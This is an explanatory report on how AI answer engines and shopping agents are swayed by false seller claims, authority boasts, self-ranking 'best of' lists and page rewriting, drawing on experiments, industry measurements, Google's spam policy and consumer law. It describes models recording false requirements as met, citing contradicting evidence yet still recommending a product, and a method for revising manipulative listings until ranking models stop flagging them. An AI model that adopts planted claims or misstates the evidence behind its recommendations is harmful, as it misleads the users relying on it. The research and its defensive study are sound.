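The false claims to meet a requirement come closest, because the other documents often contradicted them. In one example, the user needed a meeting transcription service with a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside audit of a company's security controls. When the seller's page was truthful, Gemma recorded that the required plan did not include the report and ranked the product 20th. When the page falsely claimed, in the style of a buyer's checklist, that the plan did include it, Gemma recorded the requirement as met and ranked the product first. Wen and colleagues selected this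 example as a clear failure, so it does not show how common the problem is.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model in the same study, often cited the line that disproved a claim and still recommended the product. In another selected example, Gemma labeled a page as controlled by the seller but still ranked the seller's office chair first, even though it was over the user's budget.

These experiments do not show whether a model with a search tool would look up an award before relying on it, because Wen and colleagues supplied a fixed set of documents and the other product tests gave the models only short descriptions. If models often overlook or underweight a contradiction in the text they are given, search alone may not help much. The research agents described earlier could search the web and still often adopted a planted document's conclusion.

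### Whether newer models resist better

The most encouraging evidence comes from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents buy meals or hire contractors for customers. The agents search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay. The researchers gave some restaurants false credentials, including a Michelin listing, a James Beard award nomination, an organic certification and a top health rating. In other descriptions, they called a business "#1 rated" and claimed it had 50,000 satisfied customers.

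Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it. The older GPT-4o was more vulnerable. The false credentials and popularity claims clearly raised payments from two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

Part of this resistance may instead come from how strongly all the models favored the first offer they received. They accepted it 60–100% of the time, which left little opportunity to compare credentials. But GPT-4o did this too and was still vulnerable, so it can't be the whole explanation.

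False credentials had little effect on GPT-4.1 in this market, where the restaurants also differed in their menus, prices and amenities. But a single boast made the model use one of two otherwise identical tools more than four times as often. Claims probably matter most when a model has few other facts to compare, just as shop names mattered more when search results did not show a price.

A model's release date does not reliably predict how well it resists such claims either. Chu and Hou wrote their authority claims at three strengths. The table shows how often each model recommended the invented brand over the famous one.

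| Model | Subtle | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0% | 68.8% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.8% | 55.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 99.3% | 100% |

Gemini 3 Flash is newer than GPT-4o-mini but was more susceptible to the moderate and aggressive claims. The most exaggerated version was less effective on Claude. The moderate invented claim worked on Claude 55.0% of the time, but adding social proof lowered that rate to 21.2%. A dishonest seller who doesn't know which model a customer uses may therefore do better by boasting less.

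Developers and researchers also use models for judging tasks such as grading answers or reviewing papers, and prestige can distort these judgments too. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added affiliations such as Google DeepMind or MIT to academic papers for models to assess. This reduced the models' accuracy, by as much as 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. But in the test by Jinadu and colleagues, inflated credentials did not help papers judged by GPT-5.4 or Claude.

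### Whether a warning helps

Wen and colleagues' standard prompt already warned models not to assume from vague marketing language that a product met a requirement. The researchers tested several further instructions on eight realistic types of misleading page, which combined tactics such as popularity claims, omitted flaws and expert-style language. The table shows how often the unsuitable product still reached the top three.

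| Instruction | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Accept important claims only with clear support | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
| Give reasons and cite sources | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Check the evidence for each product before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |

A stronger warning helped Gemma and Qwen somewhat but made little difference to Devstral. Asking the models for reasons and citations made two of the three worse. A misleading page can easily supply both, so a well-cited recommendation may be no more reliable than one without citations.

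The most effective instruction made the model list the important claims about each product before ranking, and mark each one as supported, contradicted or unverified. This roughly halved the rate at which unsuitable products reached Qwen's top three. But unsuitable products still reached the top three far more often than with truthful pages, where the rates were between 3% and 13%. The checks also made Devstral less likely to include one of the best products in its top three, which it did in 43.4% of cases instead of 47.9%.

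## How answer engines choose pages, and what rewriting a page achieves

In most of the experiments on sources and claims, researchers gave the model its documents. An answer engine has to find its own, so the pump maker's page must get through several steps before it can influence an answer.

### From a question to a cited answer

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical answer engine as a search engine with language models before and after it. Suppose a user asks an answer engine which pump to buy for a cellar that floods.

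A model begins by turning the question into several searches, which Google calls query fan-out. The guide to AI search features that Google (2026) announced gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The cellar question could produce "best submersible pumps" and "what size pump for a cellar". The search for the best pumps favors reviews and rankings, which is one reason companies publish self-ranking lists. A manufacturer has a better chance with the search about pump size if it explains the subject well, and its best chance is with a search that contains its own name.

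The engine then runs the searches and ranks the results. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in the search index and eligible to be shown with a text snippet, and its site must be included in those features through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. Google says it retrieves pages for its AI features with its ordinary ranking systems, so a little-known company with few links is at the same disadvantage as in normal search.

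Next, the engine passes text from the top results to the model that will write the answer, sometimes after another model has summarized each page. The test engine that Aggarwal and colleagues built used only the first five Google results, so a page in sixth place had no influence on the answer. Even when a page is used, the answering model won't see a claim that the passage or summary leaves out.

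The model's source preferences and its response to claims matter only when it writes the answer, which is also when it attaches citations. Ideally, every sentence has a citation and every cited page supports its sentence, but Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers.

Research on rewriting pages mostly covers these last steps. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most studies keep the set of retrieved pages fixed and change the text of one. This isolates the effect of the wording but does not test whether the engine would have retrieved the rewritten page.

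### Measuring visibility

The term "generative engine optimization" comes from the paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, which appeared at a conference in 2024. In ordinary search, a page's visibility is its place in the list of results. An answer that combines several pages has no such list, so the researchers measured how much of the answer cites each page:

visibility(c) = Σ words(s) × e^(−pos(s)/N) / Σ words(s)

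The upper sum runs over the sentences that cite page c and the lower one over all sentences in the answer. words(s) is the number of words in sentence s, pos(s) is its position and N is the number of sentences. The exponential term gives earlier sentences more weight because users are more likely to read them. If a sentence cites several pages, they share its words equally. The researchers then scale the results so that the visibility of all cited pages totals 100%.

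Suppose an answer has four sentences of 20 words each. The first cites the pump maker and the other three cite a trade magazine. The pump maker's sentence has 25% of the words, but the weights for the four positions are about 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37. Its visibility is therefore 0.78/2.23, or 35%.

### What the first rewriting experiment found

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 questions and used 1,000 for testing. For each question, they picked one of the five retrieved pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it in nine ways, and had the same model write new answers. With five pages competing, a page's average visibility should be about 20%.

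| Change to the page | Visibility | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| More keywords from the question | 17.7% | −8% |
| Unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Simpler language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| References to sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| More fluent writing | 24.7% | +28% |
| Statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Quotations | 27.2% | +41% |

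Rewriting a page in an authoritative tone is the change closest to ordinary self-promotion, and it was among the least effective. Aggarwal and colleagues report no significant improvement from it and conclude that answer engines are already somewhat robust to persuasive writing. It did better on a second measure, coming third behind quotations and statistics. For that measure, GPT-3.5 scored qualities such as a citation's relevance and influence.

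Quotations and statistics give the model something to repeat, which may explain why they worked better than a change of tone. They also look like evidence, whether or not they are true. One page gained visibility after the rewrite added a claim of a "staggering 70% increase" in robots' involvement in work over the last decade. GPT-3.5 wrote these additions, and the paper describes no check on their accuracy. The results therefore show the effect of adding apparent evidence. An honest company would need real figures to use the same method.

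When the researchers rewrote all five pages at once, the gains went to those that had ranked lowest in the search. Adding references raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked page by 115.1% and lowered that of the first-ranked page by 30.3%. Aggarwal and colleagues see this as a chance for small businesses to compete with large ones, though a small business would first have to reach the top five.

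They also tested the methods on Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, with 200 questions. Adding quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%. Perplexity didn't let them choose which websites it used, so they uploaded the page texts as files, which meant this test also left out the search.

### Why a later benchmark found almost no gain

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar methods on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Three of its six domains involved recommending retail products, video games or books, and the other three involved answering questions from web pages, news and debates. It measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite.

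With GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, only three of 54 results were statistically significant improvements. The best method, which put a structured summary at the top of the page, moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places. It raised 26.2% of them, lowered 12.8% and left 61.0% where they were. No method significantly helped with questions, and none reliably helped with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

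A page's position among the documents given to the model mattered far more than rewriting it. Moving a retail product's description to first place moved its citation up by 2.77 places on average. The gain was smaller in the other domains (0.70 to 1.89 places) but still larger than that from any rewrite. If an engine passes documents to the model in the order of its search results, search ranking therefore affects the answer by determining both whether a page is included and how near the top it appears.

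Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier results to the difference in measures, since a model can devote more words to a page without citing it any sooner. They add that the earlier paper's scores fall when position counts, but this is a weak argument because unmodified pages score lower too. In that paper, adding quotations raised a page's word share by 43%, and its position-adjusted share by 41%. The adjustment is mild, since even the last sentence of a long answer keeps over a third of the weight of the first.

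The results also depend on the model and the documents. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier methods on the same questions, but with different documents and a Gemini model. Quotations still raised visibility by 19%, but the gain from statistics shrank from 31% to 2%. In Puerto and colleagues' tests, adding statistics moved pages down by 0.53 places for web questions and 0.80 for debates. Companies are commonly advised to add statistics, but these results do not support that as a general rule.

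Competition reduces the gains further. Puerto and colleagues let between one and all ten sellers use the same method, and the average benefit shrank steadily toward zero as more sellers used it. The average had to shrink because a product can only move up if another moves down. Invented skincare brands also lost their advantage when all of them made authority claims. A seller may still feel forced to rewrite its page, because the others' rewrites can push an unchanged page down.

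Google also tells site owners that they don't need to write in a special way for its AI features, and that it doesn't use the "llms.txt" files that some consultants recommend. This is weaker evidence than the benchmark because Google has an interest in discouraging such tactics, but it is consistent with the benchmark's results.

### Learning what an engine rewards

The early methods relied on guesses about what makes a page more visible in an engine's answers. Wu and colleagues built a system, AutoGEO, that infers this from the answers themselves. For each question, it takes the two retrieved pages with the largest difference in visibility and has a language model explain why one did better. AutoGEO then uses other prompts to condense thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules, and a model rewrites pages to follow them.

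On a set of research questions, this raised visibility from 20.2% to 43.8% with a Gemini model. The best earlier method, more fluent writing, reached 27.8%. The gains were smaller with GPT-4o-mini (from 19.5% to 35.5%) and Claude 3 Haiku (from 20.2% to 30.5%). Each model always received the same five pages, as in the other tests.

The rules that Wu and colleagues give as examples concern a page's substance: comprehensive coverage, explanations of causes and, in e-commerce, step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations. The rules for the three engines overlapped by 79% to 84%, but the e-commerce rules overlapped with those for general questions by only 35% to 40%. A pump maker that followed the rules would write a thorough guide to choosing a pump. Such a guide can supply more of an answer because it covers more of the question, so the gain in word share doesn't mean that the model treats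 the manufacturer as more authoritative.

Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, studied product rankings, which are closer to recommendations. They adapted 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum on durable goods and matched each with ten Amazon listings. They then rewrote one listing and measured how many places it moved when a model ranked all ten. They used five models for the ranking, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

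An advertising style lowered products' rankings by 1.17 to 2.29 places, depending on the ranking model, and a confident, assertive tone lowered them by up to 1.40 places. The table compares the effects of an authoritative tone in the four studies.

| Study | Measure | Effect of an authoritative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Visibility | +2.0 points |
| Wu and colleagues | Visibility | +1.5 to +3.7 points |
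| Puerto and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Places in citation order | −0.04 to +0.11 |
| Puerto and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Places in citation order | −0.53 to +0.04 |
| Bagga and colleagues | Places in product ranking | −1.40 to −0.07 |

At best, the tone got a page a few more words in the answer, but it never made a model clearly more likely to put the page or product first.

Bagga and colleagues also had a model repeatedly revise the rewriting instructions based on the resulting rankings. Fifteen very different starting instructions, from "authoritative" to "storytelling", converged on much the same advice to match what buyers are likely to ask for, use relevant keywords, make the text easy to scan and keep to the facts. The revised instructions beat the originals in 63 of 75 comparisons. But many of the originals had worsened rankings, and with GPT-5 as the ranking model, the best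 revised instruction gained only 0.11 places.

### A clause against manipulation

The ranking prompt in *E-GEO* told the models to rank manipulative descriptions lower and list them as questionable. To test this instruction, Bagga and colleagues wrote 14 kinds of dishonest listing, including some with fake awards and certifications, invented reviews or hidden commands to the model. The kinds that a model flagged more often tended to rank worse. GPT-5 and Claude flagged listings most often.

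The researchers then tried to evade the clause by having a model revise the attacks until they ranked well without being flagged. At first, every ranking model flagged all the listings full of superlatives. After revision, each flagged fewer than 8% of them. With GPT-5, these listings went from losing an average of 4.14 places to gaining 0.52. But the revised instructions asked for a "neutral and trustworthy tone" and no exaggeration. Bagga and colleagues conclude that, under the clause, listings gain by improving their content rather than by manipulation.

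This conclusion holds better for style than for truth. A model can recognize an overblown tone from the listing alone, but it can't tell from the listing whether a soberly described award is real. The clause discourages crude boasting, which a careful liar would have little reason to use anyway. In the *SafeGEO* experiments, false claims to meet a buyer's requirement often succeeded despite a warning about vague marketing language.

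The clause may also help explain why promotional language failed here but worked so well when models chose between identical tools, since the tool experiment had no such warning. The models also had much more to compare in the Amazon listings. *E-GEO* doesn't compare the same listings with and without the clause in its main results, so those results can't show how much of the effect was due to it.

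### Third-party coverage in real answers

*Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded which sites commercial systems cited when asked about well-known and niche brands. It sorted the sites into three groups: brands' own sites or retailers' sites, "earned" coverage such as reviews and news on other sites, and social platforms. The table shows each group's share of citations.

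| Engine | Question about | Brand | Earned | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Well-known brands | 6.5% | 93.5% | 0% |
| | Niche brands | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0% |
| Claude | Well-known brands | 6.8% | 87.3% | 5.9% |
| | Niche brands | 10.6% | 86.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini | Well-known brands | 25.1% | 63.4% | 11.5% |
| | Niche brands | 21.2% | 66.4% | 12.7% |
| Perplexity | Well-known brands | 8.8% | 67.4% | 23.8% |
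| | Niche brands | 9.1% | 73.4% | 17.5% |

Earned coverage made up the largest share in every row, and it was more common than in ordinary Google results. For questions about cars in the United States, brand sites made up 39.5% of Google's results but only 18.1% of the sites that GPT-4o's search version cited. For software, the figures were 43.7% and 26.7%.

These shares do not prove that the engines are biased against companies' own pages. Chen and colleagues mostly asked for rankings, such as the ten best smartphones, and reviewers publish far more of those than manufacturers do. When they asked about buying a particular product, the brand share rose in all three systems tested. They also did not record which pages each engine retrieved but did not cite, so the preference could come from the search or from the model's choice of what to cite.

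"Earned" sources aren't necessarily independent either, because a language model sorted the sites by domain, so an article that a company had paid for on a news site would count as earned. Even so, the pump maker's own website will seldom be the main source when someone asks for the best pumps.

### Where little else exists

The balance can change when a question has few good sources. Researchers call such a topic a data void, or information gap. Germain's hot dog ranking filled one. Questions about a small company often involve another, because hardly anyone but the company has written about it. The niche-brand questions in the table do not test this case. One, for example, was about which niche fashion brands were becoming popular, a topic that fashion magazines cover.

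Alyukov and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on information gaps, although they studied Russian propaganda from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that publish false stories in bulk. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited the network.

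Nearly all of these 34 citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched a Pravda story on a subject mainstream media had not covered, such as detailed claims about laboratories in Armenia. Questions about widely debunked claims produced almost none. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited the network because they found little else, and that Russia had not successfully planted its claims in the models. The sample was small and nearly all the citations came from Copilot, so the percentages are weak evidence about answer engines in general.

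Manipulators can also exploit information gaps. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes that hostile states may be targeting these data voids on purpose. A company can do this much more easily, because it can invent a product category or an award that nobody else has mentioned and publish the only page about it. The pump maker then doesn't have to outrank a newspaper, because no newspaper has covered the topic.

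### Why visibility is not authority

None of the visibility measures account for what the answer says about the page. In the four-sentence example, the pump maker would still score 35% if the first sentence were instead a 20-word statement that no independent ranking supports the company's claim to be the leading supplier, and a longer rebuttal would raise its score.

An example from Aggarwal and colleagues shows that a page can gain visibility without changing what readers believe. The question was whether the Jacksonville Jaguars, an American football team, had ever reached the Super Bowl. A rewrite in an authoritative tone praised the team's four divisional titles as "a testament to their prowess" and raised the page's visibility by 89.1%. The page still stated that the team had never played in a Super Bowl, so the added visibility gave readers no reason to think better of the team's record.

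A higher product ranking is closer to a recommendation, but it doesn't show that the model judges the company to be authoritative either. A model may rank a pump higher because the new description states its flow rate, without judging the manufacturer to be the market leader. Testing for that judgment would require asking the engine about the company's standing before and after the rewrite, which none of the four rewriting studies did.

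The propaganda study did distinguish between citing a source and supporting its claims. Of the 34 answers that cited the Pravda network, only four used it to back a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The rest presented the network's stories among "conflicting reports", which gives a false claim some credibility even if the chatbot doesn't endorse it.

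## Companies that rank themselves first, and Google's response

A company that wants to appear in "best of" rankings can write its own. A self-ranking list is an article in which the publisher ranks its own product or organization, usually first. A pump maker, for example, might publish "The 10 Best Submersible Pumps in 2026", with its own pump at the top and nine competitors below.

All the field measurements of these lists come from firms or consultants that sell search services. These sellers benefit when companies worry about AI answers, which is a reason for caution. However, several of their results make a popular tactic look less effective than its reputation suggests.

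### Why answer engines pick up these lists

Answer engines cite lists of all kinds very often. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) reports that ranked lists received 35.7% of the citations to articles and similar content.

One reason is the wording of the searches that models generate. *Explaining listicles* (Rijo, 2026) describes an analysis of 5 million such searches from April 2026 by Peec AI, a company that tracks brands in AI answers. The models often added words that the user had not typed, including "best" in 15.33% of searches (24.3% when the user had asked for advice) and the current year in 5.44%. A title with "best" and "2026" matches these searches almost exactly.

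ChatGPT then merges the results of its searches with a method called reciprocal rank fusion. In its standard form, the score of page p is

score(p) = Σ 1/(k + rank(p))

The sum runs over the searches that returned the page, rank(p) is its position in each, and k is a constant, commonly 60. A page that comes fifth in three searches scores 3/65, or 0.046. A page that comes first in one search and is missing from the others scores 1/61, or 0.016. A general list of pumps can turn up in several related searches, while a page about a single pump usually fits only one.

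Competition was also weak at first. Ray, a search consultant, writes in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that few companies wanted to show human readers such openly biased articles. Ray dated 184 self-ranking lists from 146 brands by the month they first drew search traffic, and found that the number rose sharply in 2025. Rijo reports that the software company ClickUp had 249 articles on alternatives to competing products, all ranking ClickUp first, and that Ray found one company with 2,000 articles that each claimed first place.

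### How common they are

Estimates range from about a tenth to nearly a half, mostly because they are shares of different things.

The highest figure comes from the *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*, published by Minuttia and Convex Works in October 2026. The two firms asked Google Search and five AI systems 18,084 questions about software, then labeled the pages returned. Between 34% and 47% of the cited lists were self-promotional. Of these, 87% ranked the publisher's product first and only 16% clearly disclosed the publisher's interest. The share of lists published by vendors ranged from 12% to 76% across software categories.

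*Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026) put the figure at about 11%, using Peec AI's data. Each week from December 2025 through February 2026, Wells took the 1,000 lists that AI platforms had retrieved most often, which together received 232,000 citations. Scrunch, another company that tracks AI answers, counted pages of every kind. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a third of the cited pages Scrunch could classify were comparisons, and that roughly 30% of those ranked their publisher first.

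| Study | Counted items | Self-promotional share |
|---|---|---|
| Minuttia × Convex Works | Lists cited for software questions | 34–47% |
| Scrunch | Cited comparison pages | about 30% |
| Scrunch | All cited pages it could classify | about 10% |
| Wells | Citations of the most-retrieved lists | about 11% |

An example with invented numbers shows how the first and last rows can both be right. Suppose answer engines cite six lists from magazines and review sites 30 times each, and four lists from vendors 5 times each. Vendors then wrote 40% of the cited lists but received 10% of the citations. The questions also differed. Minuttia and Convex Works mostly asked for alternatives to a named product or comparisons between products, which vendors often write about, while Wells used questions that named no brand.

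Wells also found that self-promotional lists received 3.6% of ChatGPT's citations, compared with 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 10.4% for Perplexity. This gap may come mostly from one company's articles rather than from how well ChatGPT filters out bias. Zapier, a software company that publishes many lists, supplied about 1% of ChatGPT's sources and about 8% of those on other platforms. If most of these articles promoted Zapier, they would account for nearly the whole gap.

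All these figures come entirely or mostly from software, where the tactic is most common. The marketing newsletter Growth Memo analyzed 60,000 Google searches in August 2026 and found lists by brands or vendors in the top ten results for 46.2% of business software searches, but 6.2% of travel searches and 3.3% of food searches.

### The Ahrefs experiment

To find out whether a list changes an AI model's answer, somebody has to publish one and see what happens, because counting citations can't show this. *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes such an attempt by Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing software.

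Ahrefs published 34 self-promotional lists, reviews and opinion pieces on five domains, including its own site and the blogging platform Medium. Some promoted its tool for tracking AI answers, and others promoted Ahrefs Evolve, its new conference. Between February 7 and May 31, 2026, the company collected 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot to questions such as "best SEO conferences 2026". (SEO is search engine optimization.)

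The first pages went online on February 13. Makosiewicz looked at each combination of question and assistant in which the conference had not appeared during the preceding six days. It later appeared in 72 of these combinations, and 82% of the new mentions were in answers that cited one of Ahrefs' pages. For the established Ahrefs brand, the figure was 6%. Third-party pages already covered Ahrefs well, so its own pages had little to add. Self-published pages mattered most when little else had been published on the subject, as with the Russian propaganda sites.

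The effect depended heavily on the assistant. Copilot named the conference in almost no answers before the launch, then in 39% in March, 57% in April and 65% in May. Gemini's mentions rose less steadily, Perplexity's hardly changed, and ChatGPT never named the conference in this comparison. The effect also depended on the question, with the conference appearing across the assistants in 66.4% of answers about the best SEO conferences but only 15.8% of answers about the best marketing conferences, a broader field in which Ahrefs is a less obvious choice.

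Of the answers that cited one of the conference pages, 43% never named the conference and instead recommended other events from the same page. Of the answers that cited pages about Ahrefs' tools, 11% did not name the company. When assistants retrieved a conference page without showing it as a source, 74% of the answers left the conference out.

The citations also changed from day to day. About a quarter of the pages that an assistant cited for a given question appeared only once. Between its first and last citation, a page typically appeared on only one day in three, even though Ahrefs had not changed it. A company that checks its visibility on a single day could easily misjudge it.

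This instability also weakens the experiment's baseline. If a brand appears in 10% of an assistant's daily answers to a question, the chance that it is missing on six days in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Some of the "new" mentions of Ahrefs may therefore have been old ones that happened not to show up between February 7 and 12. Chance is less likely to explain the new mentions of the conference, because so many of the answers that mentioned it cited a page that had not existed before. But Ahrefs had no control, meaning a comparable conference without such pages, and other publicity for a new event could have contributed to the rise. The experiment also counted mentions rather than recommendations.

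### Cited but not recommended

Ray found a similar pattern in Google's AI Overviews, which appeared for 80 of 100 searches for the best software of a given type. In answers from three dates between April 15 and June 8, 2026, the Overviews cited self-ranking lists 323 times. In 224 of those cases (69%), the Overview did not recommend the company that published the list.

For "best survey software", for example, the AI Overview cited two lists in which Pollfish promoted itself. It left Pollfish out of its recommendations and instead named Qualtrics, SurveyMonkey, Google Forms and Typeform, all of which Pollfish had listed as competitors. In the categories Ray examined more closely, the recommended brands usually had many more links from other sites and more mentions in AI answers than the brands that were only cited.

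Ray concludes that Google probably now chooses its recommendations separately from its sources, and that a self-ranking list can count in favor of the publisher's rivals. The 69% figure does not establish either point. Ray reports no figure from before the supposed change, and Google may have been leaving these brands out all along. Famous competitors such as SurveyMonkey would probably have appeared in the answer without Pollfish's list. And if a little-known brand would otherwise almost never be recommended, appearing as a recommendation in 31% of the answers that cite its list would be a success.

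Scrunch's study supplies part of the missing comparison. It covered seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and AI Overviews, from May 17 to June 30, 2026. Scrunch compared answers from the same assistant to the same question about the same brand, some of which cited the brand's self-ranking list and some of which did not. The measure is

lift = P(recommended | list cited) − P(recommended | list not cited)

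The recommendation rate rose from about 4% to about 7%, and the mention rate rose from 19% to 39%. In 63.9% of answers that cited a self-ranking list, the assistant recommended no company.

A brand that is becoming more popular might get more citations and more recommendations at the same time, without one causing the other. To test for this, Scrunch looked only at answers that didn't cite the list, and compared those where the assistant cited it in a later answer to the same question with those where it didn't. A later citation can't influence an earlier answer, so any difference in recommendations between the two groups must have another cause. That difference was a quarter to a third as large as the original lift, and subtracting it leaves an effect of roughly 2 percentage points.

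The next table shows how often answers that cited a company's list or page left the company out. The last column gives the same rate for answers that did not cite it. Scrunch's figures are calculated from its mention rates.

| Measurement | Left out, page cited | Left out, page not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs, new conference | 43% | Not reported |
| Ahrefs, established brand | 11% | Not reported |
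| Ray, AI Overviews | 69% | Not reported |
| Scrunch, seven AI systems | 61% | 81% |

Ray's figure doesn't by itself show that the lists backfire, because Scrunch found a similar figure in a study where the lists helped. An answer that cites the pump maker's list but omits the pump maker is disappointing for the company, but the list has hurt the company only if it would have done better without it.

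Scrunch's comparison still can't fully establish cause. It accounts for brands that are gaining popularity but not for differences between individual answers. A long answer tends to cite more pages and name more brands than a short one, so citations and mentions could rise together even if the list had no effect. The Ahrefs researchers decided when the pages appeared, but their experiment had no control group. The counts by Ray, Wells, and Minuttia and Convex Works describe what answer engines do but can't show what a list changes. None of these firms has run a stronger test, such as publishing lists for a random half of 40 little-known products and comparing how often assistants recommend each group.

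### What Google's spam policy covers

Google's spam policies list practices that can lower a site's ranking in search results or get it removed. On May 15, 2026, Google changed the policies' opening sentence, and Schwartz gives both versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old version defined spam as techniques to deceive users or manipulate Google's systems "into ranking content highly". The new version refers to "featuring content prominently" and adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example.

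Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes this as a clarification that the existing policies "also apply to generative AI responses". Google therefore did not announce a new offense, and its policies do not mention self-ranking lists.

The closest rule bans scaled content abuse, which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, with little value for users. It applies however the pages are made, including by human writers. According to a guide Google published the same day, making separate pages for every variation of a search breaks this rule if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. One list of pumps would probably not count as scaled abuse, but 200 nearly identical lists for basements, boats and garden ponds might.

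The guide is milder about planting praise on other sites. It tells site owners that seeking "inauthentic 'mentions'" is less helpful than it might seem, and lists this among the tactics they can ignore. Google has a separate policy on content published on another site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. In August 2026, penalties under that policy stopped affecting results for users in the European Economic Area, where Google may now rank such pages separately from the rest of the site.

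### Evidence of enforcement

Google said in April 2026 that it knew about low-quality lists and was working to combat them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026). It has since released several spam updates, but its public record shows no action that names these lists. Google described the June 24 update only as "a normal spam update" for all languages and locations, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026). That update took two days. Another ran from August 18 to 21, according to Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026). *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes reports that the August update mainly hit mass-produced AI text. A further update began in September and finished in October, according to *November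 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (Schwartz, 2026).

The first signs of a crackdown came earlier, in January 2026, when several software companies' visibility in Google search fell by 29–49% within weeks. Ray examined these companies in *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* and found that their blogs each contained 10 to 340 self-ranking lists. Ray acknowledged other possible causes. The companies had also published large amounts of apparently AI-written text, used templates for hundreds of pages, and put new dates on old articles. A few sites without many self-ranking lists also lost visibility.

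Grow and Convert, an agency that writes product lists for clients, disputes that Google was targeting the lists. It points out that they made up less than 10% of the articles on each blog in Ray's examples, and that Ray never measured the traffic to the lists alone. These are good objections, but the agency's own evidence is weaker. It chose six articles from its clients' pages and shows that they held their positions in Google. However, the agency says it never presents its clients' lists as rankings, so these articles can't show how Google treats lists that rank the publisher first.

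Growth Memo tracked the same 2,400 searches from January to August 2026. Lists of all kinds held the top position in about 19–20% of searches in January and 15–16% in August. But 62% of the vendors' own lists gained traffic over that period, and the median page gained 38%. These traffic figures may be too favorable, since the sample probably leaves out pages that Google had removed from the results by August.

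Two findings from AI answers also seem to conflict, though both can be true. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports that citations of lists fell by 30% from December to January, while Wells found no sign of filtering in the same winter. Wells measured the self-promotional share of citations within a sample of lists, and that share stays the same if all lists lose citations at an equal rate.

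Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports the clearest change, which Ray found in a later follow-up. Citations of self-ranking lists fell 38%, and AI Overviews that used such a list left out its publisher 83% of the time, up from 69% in the June study. This is consistent with Google discounting the lists, but it could also follow from changes in ordinary search ranking, which supplies the pages for AI Overviews. No published evidence separates the effect of the May policy wording from that of Google's other changes that year.

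### What consumer law prohibits

A company can lose visitors through a search penalty, and it can also be fined if it breaks consumer law. In the United States, section 465.6 of the Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews and testimonials has applied since October 21, 2024. It prohibits a business from misrepresenting that a website or organization it controls provides "independent reviews or opinions" about a category that includes its own products. Falsely implying independence is enough to break the rule, and violations can bring civil penalties.

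A review site that the pump maker secretly owned would be a clear violation. A list on the company's own website that says "we make the first pump on this list" would probably be lawful, because it does not claim to be independent. Cases in between are harder, such as a company blog that says its ranking comes from impartial tests. Minuttia and Convex Works found a low rate of clear disclosure, which suggests that many lists could raise this question, although a reader may also recognize the vendor from the web address.

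European Union law deals more directly with claims about awards and partners. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans some practices toward consumers outright, including displaying a quality mark without permission and falsely claiming that a business or product has been "approved, endorsed or authorised by a public or private body". The directive's general rule on misleading actions also covers claims about a trader's status, affiliations and awards. Under that rule, a literally true statement can be unlawful if its presentation deceives the average consumer and is likely to affect a purchase. If the pump maker advertises that it "works with" a university because an employee once gave a guest lecture there, the claim may be unlawful even if the words are true.

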